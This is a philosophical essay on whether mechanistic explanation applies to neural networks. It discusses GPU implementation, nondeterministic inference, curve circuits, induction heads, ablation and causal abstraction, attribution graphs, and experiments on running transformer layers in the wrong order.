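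Fuentes explains medium-independence with two of Piccinini's examples. A mousetrap can use a spring, or a laser detector that drops a cage, but it has to act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another is less restricted, because it can represent the numbers in any material with enough distinguishable states. Most processes that scientists study are not medium-independent. In *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, Rescorla gives the example of digestion, which depends on the biochemistry of particular enzymes and organs. Some philosophers now prefer the term "medium flexibility", as in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025).

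The account needs to exclude systems that only appear to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock warming in the morning sun, which passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label these 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to carry out the same computation as a logic gate that keeps reversing its own output. But the sun, rather than the rock's previous temperature, causes each rise, and the rock has no parts with the function of computing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly requires that the physical system divide into suitable parts whose causal relations match the structure of the computation.

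Treating computation as a physical process also explains how a computer can make errors. Suppose a computer running the exclusive-or network has a faulty memory chip and returns 1 for the input (1, 1). We would say that it got the answer wrong. But if all that matters is the pattern of causes, we could equally say that it correctly computed a different function, "inclusive or", which returns 1 when at least one input is on. The mechanistic account can explain why the first description is better, because a machine, unlike a mathematical function, can fail to do what it is supposed to do.

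The drawback is that a description of a computation, like the exclusive-or equations, includes almost nothing about timing. On Piccinini's account, a running network's mechanism therefore has rates and durations, but they are not part of the description of which computation it performs.

Some critics doubt that anything so abstract can be a mechanism. Coelho Mollo, whose work Fuentes discusses, thinks that only the physical implementation is one, and that we should identify computations by their function instead. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the mechanistic account fails on both ways of understanding medium-independence. Fuentes summarises the problem with a cylinder lock, which responds only to the shape of a key. If selective sensitivity is enough for medium-independence, the lock is a computer. If medium-independence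 requires rules that make no reference to a medium, the brain may not compute, because neural processes don't appear to follow such rules.

Fuentes replies to such critics by distinguishing *orders* of mechanism. The example is a half-adder, a device that adds two binary digits and returns the last digit of the sum and the digit to carry. A half-adder built from transistors and one built from vacuum tubes are different first-order mechanisms because they have different concrete parts. But both may have the same arrangement of logic gates, which Fuentes counts as a second-order mechanism. The table of inputs and outputs is even more abstract, but it isn't a mechanism of any order because it has no parts.

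More than one order is needed because experiments alone can't reveal the shared mechanism. To test whether something is a working part, scientists block it and stimulate it to see whether the outcome changes, and check that it is active when the whole system runs. On a vacuum-tube adder, these experiments will always identify vacuum tubes as the working parts. Fuentes therefore adds the rule that an explanation of a computation should use components common to a whole class of computing systems and leave out the rest. For digital circuits these can be logic gates, and for neural networks they are abstract neurons and their weighted connections. On this view, the counting network and the difference network are different higher-order mechanisms that compute the same function.

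Fuentes also discusses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Enthusiasts have built giant cells inside the game, each a block of 2,048 by 2,048 ordinary cells. The giant cells follow the same rules as ordinary ones but update only once every 35,328 steps of the original game. Fuentes uses this to argue that a computation isn't tied to one level of a system. But if the game of giant cells is the same higher-order mechanism as the original, then no particular speed can be part of what makes it that mechanism.

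### Units and cores

Fuentes requires each step in a computational explanation to match something that every machine implementing the computation does. It isn't obvious that neural networks meet this requirement, because the chips that run large networks are not laid out like the networks themselves.

A layer mainly computes a weighted sum for each of its units. When the network processes many tokens, the chip can put their vectors into the rows of one matrix and the units' weights into the columns of another, then multiply the two. Each entry in the result is one unit's sum for one token. Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain many cores that work in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that software divides the result into rectangular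 tiles and assigns each tile to a core.

With 1,024 tokens, 1,024 units and tiles of 128 by 128, there are 64 tiles. One core computes the sums of 128 units for 128 tokens, while each unit's work is spread over eight tiles. If there are too few tiles to occupy all the chip's cores, the software can also split individual sums. Two cores might each add up half of the products for one unit and one token, and the chip would then combine the halves.

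A unit is not part of the chip the way a channel is part of a neuron's membrane. The closest thing it has to a permanent physical counterpart is its column of weights in memory. If we read DavidChalmers's causal account of computation strictly, as requiring a separate piece of hardware for every unit, this would disqualify the network. Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 account requires that, for each variable in the computation, some part of the machine have physical states that correspond to the variable's values. A GPU can meet this requirement more easily, because a stored number can correspond to a variable's value even if its address changes from one run to the next.

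Philosophers of mechanism have reasons to accept the more relaxed view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, a mechanism's parts can be spread out, and one entity can perform different activities at different stages. The chip computes every unit's weighted sum, and later steps depend on it. The activity Fuentes requires therefore occurs, although no fixed part of the chip is responsible for it.

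Rabiza mentions *neuromorphic* hardware, whose design imitates nervous systems, as a rare case in which physical nodes may correspond one to one with a network's units. An engineer could then point to a unit and disconnect it. The units of the same trained network could therefore be concrete parts on one machine but not on another.

### How long a running network takes

Running the network on a particular machine also gives it durations we can measure. Thinking Machines Lab timed one GPU running Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on 1,000 requests with replies of 90 to 110 tokens. The job took 26 seconds with standard software, or roughly 0.26 milliseconds per token.

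That figure is an average for the whole chip, which worked on many replies at once, so it isn't the time one reader would have waited for one token. No reply can have taken longer than the whole 26-second job, so the average wait for each token of a 100-token reply was at most about a quarter of a second. The 26 seconds also include the time spent reading the prompts. A chip can process many tokens of a prompt in parallel because it has them all from the start, but it has to produce a reply's tokens one after another.

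With the same weights, the same job took 55 seconds using different software for adding up the numbers, and 42 seconds after some improvements. On the permissive reading of the 2000 definition, this is enough, because the activities had some duration in every case. On the demanding reading, it depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the model gives a particular answer, we can usually leave out whether it took 26 seconds or 55. Rabiza acknowledges exceptions, such as inadequate hardware for recognising images in a self-driving car. To explain why the car failed to brake in time, how long the computation took may be the most important fact about it.

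### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab wanted slower software because faster software can give different answers to the same question. A language model normally picks its next token partly at random, but users can set it to always pick the most probable token, which should make it give the same reply every time. The researchers used this setting and sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a much larger Qwen model 1,000 times. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

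All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The researchers shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time and got 102 different totals.

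In some GPU operations, results can be added in whatever order the cores finish. Many people had assumed that this was why the order varied in language models, but a model's forward pass normally doesn't use these operations. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

The batch size varied because a server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests depends on how busy it is. For a small batch, the software may split each sum among several cores or use a different chip instruction, which changes the order in which it adds the numbers. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and builds on the fix.

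The fix is also good evidence for the diagnosis. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that groups the additions the same way whatever the batch size. With this one change, all 1,000 replies were identical.

We need to include the hardware only when explaining some phenomena. An explanation in terms of units and weights could account for the first 102 tokens, which were the same in every run. At the next token, the two continuations must have been almost equally probable, and a rounding difference was enough to change which one was produced. The grouping of the additions is therefore relevant to why one reply contained "New York City", and by Craver and Kaplan's standard an explanation that omits it is less complete.

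The result also shows which temporal features matter. The grouping is an order, in that it fixes which sums the machine needs before it can compute others, and one could write it into the equations with brackets and a rounding rule. The speed of the cores made no direct difference. It would have if the popular theory had been correct, because the chip would have added results in the order the cores finished them. Timing did matter indirectly, since the size of a batch depends on when other people send their requests.

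Rabiza writes that a network's operation shows "the deterministic regularity characteristic of genuine mechanisms" under stable conditions. This claim holds if the conditions include the other inputs in the batch. He also acknowledges that his approach typically misses effects of the interaction between software and hardware, and these 80 replies are a clear example of such an effect.

### Explanations in terms of real entities

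Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks operate internally. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose one for the whole field, requiring explanations to be falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, to concern the model and not the larger system around it, and to be *ontic*, meaning they consist of "real, physical entities". They contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealisations to make a phenomenon easier to understand or predict.

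This is hard to reconcile with their description of neural networks as "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". If a network is abstract, no explanation of how it works can consist of physical entities, unless the explanation is about the computer that runs it.

Their test for a good explanation doesn't remove the difficulty. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match those in the model. This test is useful because it can distinguish steps that the network goes through from invented ones. Someone who thought that the counting network looked up its answers would predict all four outputs correctly, but would have no reason to expect h1 to be 2 when both inputs are on. But the test only compares numbers, and one could do it with pencil and paper, so passing it doesn't show that an explanation refers to anything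 physical.

The most charitable reading is that "ontic" explanations cite steps that really occur when a machine runs the network. Fuentes's higher-order mechanisms would support this reading, because a weighted sum can be a real step in a physical process even if no fixed part of the chip performs it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would then have to limit their claim about abstractness to the network's specification.

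They would also have to qualify their statement that interpretability experiments are "perfectly reproducible". Calculations with the ideal equations are, and Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make a server's calculations reproducible too. But on an ordinary server, the model's probabilities can shift slightly with the number of other requests, so repeating an experiment on an unchanged model may give a different result.

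## What counts as a part and an activity in a trained network

Fuentes treats abstract neurons and their weighted connections as the parts of a neural network's mechanism. Engineers choose these parts before training, and training then gives them functions that nobody planned. One neuron, a pattern across hundreds of neurons, or a group of neurons in several layers may perform a particular function.

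Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend studying large networks the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break down what an organism does into simpler functions, search for the part that performs each one, and sometimes put the parts back together to check their account. Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefits with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers explained this mistake by finding neurons that respond to both images and written words. Showing that the label influenced the answer would not have explained why the network relied on it.

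### Neurons, features and circuits

A single neuron is the most obvious candidate for a part. It has a fixed place in the design, and its output, or *activation*, affects later neurons. Rabiza counts neurons among a network's entities, and operations such as ReLU among its activities.

However, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They call such neurons *polysemantic*. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can interpret that weight on its own.

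The same network has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no car neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*. They think it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

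Because of superposition, many researchers prefer to treat *features* as the parts. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, or a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, a feature that adds the first to twice the second has a value of 5. A single neuron is the special case in which every other neuron has a weight of zero.

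Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as the sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Rabiza describes a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

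A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it more narrowly as the smallest such set responsible for a task. On either definition, a circuit is more like a mechanism than a part, because it has its own parts and organisation. But it can also be part of a larger mechanism, just as a sodium channel has its own mechanism and is also part of a nerve cell's mechanism.

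### How InceptionV1 detects curves

One early layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced how the earlier layers produce these responses:

1. Neurons known as Gabor filters respond to edges at particular angles.
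2. Their outputs combine to produce rough line detectors, or "proto-lines".
3. Proto-lines combine to produce line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. Lines and early curves combine to produce the full curve detectors.

The last step depends on where the earlier detectors are active. A curve detector receives input from a five-by-five grid of positions. Its weights from an early detector with a similar orientation are positive along the curve and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere, so it responds most when short pieces of curve line up. Its weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the curve.

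The entities here are neurons, and their activities are to excite and inhibit other neurons. Suppose, to simplify, that a curve detector adds the outputs of three early detectors along its curve, subtracts the output of one opposing detector and a further 2, then applies ReLU. If the first three each output 1 and the opposing detector outputs 0, the result is 1. If the opposing detector also outputs 1, it suppresses the response to 0.

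The evidence for this account is unusually good. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments. The first is that images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves. Photographs that activate them strongly also contain curves, and when the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the next one started. Kästner and Crook point out that the neurons also responded to artificial images of curves, whatever the curves' colour or fill, which ruled out the rival explanation that the neurons recognise a few particular curved objects.

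The most striking evidence is the handmade copy described earlier, whose neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, explains that the researcher set its weights without looking at the original ones. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but many of its neurons are rotated versions of one another, which Shah says reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

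Shah notes that the copy couldn't handle variations in colour and texture as the original could, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. The account has no missing stage between edges and curves, but it leaves out some of the causes at each stage.

In 2021, a list of the parts that detect curves would have been incomplete even if it had included every neuron in the network's best-studied family. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found curve features at orientations that had no matching neuron. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a fault of the method, and trained two more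 autoencoders with stronger penalties for using many features at once. The double-curve feature weakened and the other two strengthened.

### How induction heads continue a sequence

Language models are good at continuing patterns that appeared earlier in a text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, the model can assign a higher probability to "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues found out how very small transformers do this by studying models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

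The mechanism needs two attention heads. A *previous-token head* in the first layer writes a record of the preceding token into each token's stream. An *induction head* in the second layer compares the current token with these records. When it finds a match, it attends to the token that holds the matching record. That token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the induction head raises its score as a prediction for the next token.

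Consider the sequence A B C A, for which the head should predict B. Suppose that a match between the current token and a record scores 5, and that anything else scores 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | C |
| Match with the current token, A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight (rounded) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

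Almost all the attention goes to position 2, so the head copies B. If we delete the records, all four scores are 0 and the attention spreads evenly. Half of it falls on the two As, so the head wrongly favours A. If we swap the records at positions 2 and 3, the head attends to position 3 and predicts C.

The parts are the two heads and the records that pass between them. The activities are recording, matching and copying. The organisation of the parts is essential, since the induction head can't use a record that the other head hasn't written. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

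In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head has to attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. Because the order is random, the head can't be relying on a memorised list of which words usually go together.

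### Whether copying and suppressing are activities

Most activities in biology have a more basic description. For example, biologists count a transmitter binding to a receptor as an activity, even though it can also be described as charged molecules attracting one another. By the same reasoning, copying could count as an activity of an attention head, even though a sceptic could object that the head only multiplies and adds numbers and that "copying" is just a name we give to the result.

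Woodward (2002) holds in *What Is a Mechanism?* that a relationship between two things is productive if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the first. If we replace B in the example with a new token, D, an induction head should raise the score of D. Saying that the head copies is therefore more informative than saying that it multiplies by a matrix, because every attention head does that and many don't copy.

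Copying is harder to define exactly. A head's effect on predictions can be written as a matrix with a row and a column for every token, where the diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own score. Elhage and colleagues wanted a test that a computer could apply to every head, so they classified a head as copying if this matrix had mostly positive *eigenvalues*, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. By this test, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model copied.

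The researchers acknowledge that the test can go wrong. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this matrix:

| | Effect of token 1 | Effect of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the score of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| On the score of token 2 | 5 | 6 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 4, so the head passes, even though token 1 lowers its own score. Some heads in larger models also seem to copy something other than a token, such as the gender or tense of nearby words.

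*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) divides copying further, distinguishing heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words. If the next word to copy is "windowpane", which the model splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the first kind attends to "window" and the second to "ane". Both count as copying, but a good explanation should specify which one occurs, because either can fail without the other.

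A different worry about suppressing is that nothing passes from one part to the other. Woodward discusses a similar case in the bacterium *E. coli*. A repressor protein normally stops the cell from making the enzymes that digest lactose. When lactose is present, a related molecule binds to the repressor and disables it, so the cell starts making the enzymes. The molecule doesn't obviously transfer any energy to enzyme production, but it still causes the production, because production changes when we add or remove lactose.

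By the same reasoning, the opposing detector in the simplified curve circuit suppresses the response, because setting the detector's output to 0 restores the response. But this depends on the image. If only one of the three early detectors is active, the curve detector's total is below zero even without the opposing detector, which therefore makes no difference to the curve detector's output. The negative weight is present in both cases, but the opposing detector suppresses the response only in the first. A network's weights alone therefore aren't enough to determine which activities take place when it processes a particular image.

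### How experiments identify parts

In 2007 Craver proposed a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism, known as *mutual manipulability*. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate its three conditions for a component X of a system S:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to what X does changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes what X does.

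The main example is a roundworm that backs away when somebody touches its head. A sensory neuron is part of the mechanism if silencing it stops the worm from reversing, and if touching the worm to make it reverse also makes the neuron fire.

Critics including Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that the third condition is incoherent because the neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, so the response can't be a separate cause of it. Craver and colleagues agree that a whole can't cause what its own parts do. They reply that experimenters change the input, here the touch, and that a component is something on the causal path between the input and the output. They call this *causal betweenness*. Harinen had already proposed a similar account in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014).

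Craver and colleagues now recommend that scientists match experiments on a component with experiments on the whole system, which they say preserves the purpose of the original test without the confusion. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that it does. For neural networks, causal betweenness is easier to apply, since a forward pass has a definite input and output, and researchers can inspect and change every number in between.

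They do so in two main ways. *Ablation* disables a part, often by setting its output to zero. *Activation patching* saves a part's activation while the network processes one input and inserts it while the network processes another. Ablation can show that a part matters, and patching can also show what information it carries. Swapping the two records in the A B C A example is a simple form of patching, and it shows that the records determine where the induction head attends.

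Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models. They concluded that induction heads cause most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, in small attention-only models. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. For example, in-context learning improved sharply when induction heads appeared during training.

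Later experiments have supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of disabling every induction head in three larger models as they predicted artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so something else must have contributed. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

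*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also reports disabling the top induction head in small models, but compares this with disabling the whole feed-forward block in the same layer. Disabling the block had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest model, it reduced the measure of in-context learning by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

This doesn't count against the induction head, because a mechanism can have many parts, but it shows that an ablation reveals little by itself. The block may help with copying, or later layers may work badly without its usual output, just as removing either the tuner or the battery silences a radio. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to find out what the block does as well as whether the network needs it.

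Not everything that researchers call "mechanistic" involves such tests. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish technical from cultural uses of the word. The narrow technical use refers to research on a network's causal mechanisms, and the broad one to any research on its internals. The cultural uses refer to interpretability research in general or to the work of a particular community of researchers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that when this community began to engage with academic researchers on language processing, some of the academics accused it of rediscovering methods they already had.

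In *probing*, one of these older methods, a researcher trains a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner's view that explanations must rest on interventions would therefore exclude a part that only a probe has identified. The mutual manipulability criterion would also exclude it, because nobody has shown that changing the part changes anything else.

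### Whether the parts can change independently

Woodward adds that it must be possible in principle to change how one component of a mechanism behaves without changing how the others behave. In his example of a block sliding down a slope, greasing the slope reduces friction but doesn't affect gravity, so the two are separate components. If changing one supposed component always changes the behaviour of another, we have probably divided the system in the wrong place.

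Attention heads pass this test easily. If we alter the weights of the previous-token head, the induction head receives different records, but it still matches and copies by the same rule.

It is harder to say what counts as one neuron in an image network. InceptionV1 applies the same set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a curve anywhere. We can think of this as a separate neuron at each position, but editing the weights of one also edits the weights of the rest. By Woodward's test, the curve detector is a single component that works in many places. However, a researcher can overwrite the activation at one position and leave the others alone, which suggests many components. The answer depends on whether we are explaining how the network detects curves in general or how it detected one in the corner of a particular photograph.

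Features are a harder case because they share neurons. If a layer of two neurons has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, increasing one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each, so we can't change one without disturbing the rest. Olah and colleagues note that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which would make the disturbance much smaller in a large layer. Features may therefore satisfy Woodward's condition only approximately. That seems good enough for most purposes, since parts of the body also interfere with one another slightly, but it makes being a part a matter of degree.

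### Whether there is only one correct division

Researchers can use *causal abstraction* to distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the counting and difference networks for exclusive-or. They match each variable in a proposed algorithm with something in the network, intervene on both, and check whether the results agree.

Suppose the algorithm is to count the inputs that are on and subtract 2 if both are on. We match the count with h1, run the counting network on (1, 1), and replace h1 with its value for (1, 0), which is 1. The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the algorithm gives the same answer if we change its count to 1. In the difference network, the same replacement gives an output of 1, so the algorithm doesn't describe that network.

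More than one explanation often passes such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

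Researchers usually match an algorithm's variables with simple features of a network, such as neurons or directions in its activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the matching can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, even though those models can't do the task.

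This resembles the rock in the sun, which seems to compute only because somebody has chosen convenient labels for its temperatures. If the matching is complicated enough, it performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Allowing only simple matchings avoids this problem, but researchers then need a reason to believe that the network stores information simply. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without an assumption about how networks encode information.

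Some kinds of non-uniqueness are harmless. A person can live with either kidney alone, yet both are real parts of the body. Two circuits that can each do the whole job may likewise both be real, with one as a backup. Bricken and colleagues could obtain a coarse or a fine set of features by changing the size of the dictionary. This is also harmless as long as the fine features are divisions of the coarse ones, just as biologists can describe an organism as both organs and cells.

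The problem is more serious when two algorithms fit the same activations equally well but imply different accounts of what the network is doing. Further interventions may distinguish between them, as they do for the counting and difference networks. If no possible intervention could, it is hard to see what would make one description of the mechanism right and the other wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) treats the division of networks into parts as one of three problems that philosophers can help with. In the literature on mechanisms, Craver and colleagues write that there is no such thing as the mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for particular things that it does. If the same is true of networks, we should expect to divide a network differently depending on the phenomenon being explained.

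The parts can also differ between models that do the same thing. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an extra component designed for copying. These models copied repeated random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, yet in one comparison they had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The counts depend on the researchers' cutoff, which required a head's average attention to the right token to exceed 0.3. But the comparison suggests that we can't infer from finding induction heads in one model how much of the copying they do in another.

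### Gaps in attribution graphs

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic began tracing much larger mechanisms with *attribution graphs*, which they introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its results included evidence of planning ahead in poems. Each attribution graph covers one prompt and shows which features were active. Its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

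To draw the graph, the researchers replace the model's feed-forward steps with features that approximate them. The approximation is never exact, so they add *error nodes* for the difference. If a feed-forward step adds 10 to some quantity and the features account for 8, an error node supplies the other 2. Error nodes have arrows leading to later parts of the graph but none leading into them.

An error node has effects but no causes, so the graph lacks productive continuity there and is only a mechanism sketch. The gap in Zamecnik's diagram was different, because in 1953 nobody knew what put the amino acids in order. Anthropic's researchers have all the weights and can calculate exactly how the model arrived at the missing 2, but they lack a description of that calculation in terms of parts that people can understand. The graph's gap is therefore in the explanation and doesn't show that the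 model's mechanism is discontinuous.

How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. If almost all the influence on an answer passes through features, the graph approximates a continuous account well. If much of it passes through error nodes, the graph may omit the main cause. When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward steps in a smaller model with their best set of features, its most probable next token matched the original model's only about half the time. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also tested their accounts by changing features in the original model and checking whether its answers changed as the graph predicted, which gives some protection against missing causes hidden in the errors.

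The original graphs also took the attention weights as given, so they could show that a head moved information from an earlier token to a later one but not why it attended to the earlier one. For an induction head, this leaves out the matching step, which is needed to explain why the head copies B instead of C. Later in 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic began to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token the head attends to.

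## Order, rate and duration within a single forward pass

An induction head can match records only after another head has written them, so at least some of a network's parts have to work in a certain order. Machamer and colleagues' definition also requires that the order be temporal and that the activities have a rate and a duration, but a network's equations don't specify any of these.

### Dependency order

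The *dependency order* of a computation places each step after the steps whose results it needs. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden units h1 and h2 both come before the output, but a machine can compute either one first or both at once.

A transformer allows more freedom in the order of computation. A token's vector at one layer depends only on the vectors of that token and earlier tokens at the layer below. A computer can therefore run every token of a prompt through the first layer before starting the second, or run the first token through all the layers before starting on the next token. Both orders give the same results, apart from rounding differences.

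A sceptic could say that this order is only logical, like the order of premises and conclusion in a proof.

The order becomes temporal when something runs the network, whether a chip or a student with a pencil. Suppose the chip or student produces y by combining stored values of h1 and h2. Those values are then among the causes of the result. A cause can't come after its effect, so the chip or student must have both values before it can finish computing y.

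An intervention can reveal this order. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 0. If a researcher overwrites h1 with 0 before the machine computes y, the output is −2, but if they do so afterwards, the output is still 0. The equations don't represent this difference, because in them changing h1 always changes y.

The argument covers only machines that compute the intermediate values. A lookup table has no h1, so nothing in it has to come before y. Engineers can also shorten a chain of steps. If two successive layers had no ReLU between them, they could multiply the layers' matrices together in advance, and the machine would do in one step what the equations do in two.

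The argument also concerns when a step finishes, not when it starts. A chip can add h1 to a running total for y before h2 is known. In a circuit that represents values as continuous voltages, y may start changing as soon as h1 does, but settle only after h1 and h2 have both settled.

Biological steps overlap in the same way. In DNA replication, another example from the 2000 paper, the double helix unwinds and exposes bases, and complementary bases bond to them. A base can't bond until its partner is exposed, but bonding can go on in one place while the helix unwinds in another. As in the network, the steps are ordered because the later one uses something the earlier one produces. A running network therefore has a temporal order in the sense that matters in biology, even though some of its steps have no fixed order relative to one another.

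### Running layers in the wrong order

Dependency order shows which values a step needs, but not how much those values affect its result. Formally, each layer of a transformer depends on every layer below it. Researchers have tested how much this dependence matters by running the layers of trained models in the wrong order.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on a million tokens of text. Deeper models lost less accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some operations can change places without affecting the result, though they called for more experiments. However, deleting or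 moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

The residual stream probably explains much of this robustness. Suppose the stream holds a single number, 10. One layer adds a tenth of the current value, and another adds 2. The stream goes from 10 to 11 to 13 in that order, and from 10 to 12 to 13.2 in the opposite order. Swapping the layers changes the result by only 0.2, while deleting the one that adds 2 leaves 11. The order matters little because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because neither addition depends much on the other. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites older evidence that image networks still worked after layers were deleted only if they had connections that carried a layer's input past it.

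Some layers can't be swapped, however. In the two-layer models that contain induction heads, running the second attention layer first would leave the induction head with no records to match. This would have the same effect as deleting the records did in the A B C A example, where the head then wrongly favoured A.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes. They kept the outer layers of Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, in place and did one of the following with the middle layers:

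- skipped them
- ran them in reverse
- ran them in a random order
- ran them side by side on the same input and averaged the results
- replaced them all with copies of the central layer

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most harm and soon lowered performance to chance, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same thing. Reversing or shuffling them lowered performance gradually and did less harm than leaving them out. Shuffling did less harm than reversing, perhaps because reversing puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas shuffling leaves half the pairs in the right order on average.

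Running the layers side by side and averaging their outputs removes the dependencies between layers. On most tests this lowered performance only gradually, but maths word problems were an exception. Feeding the average back through the same layers, for three rounds in total, recovered much of the loss. This makes sense if some layers depend on the outputs of others, because in the second round each layer can use what the others added in the first.

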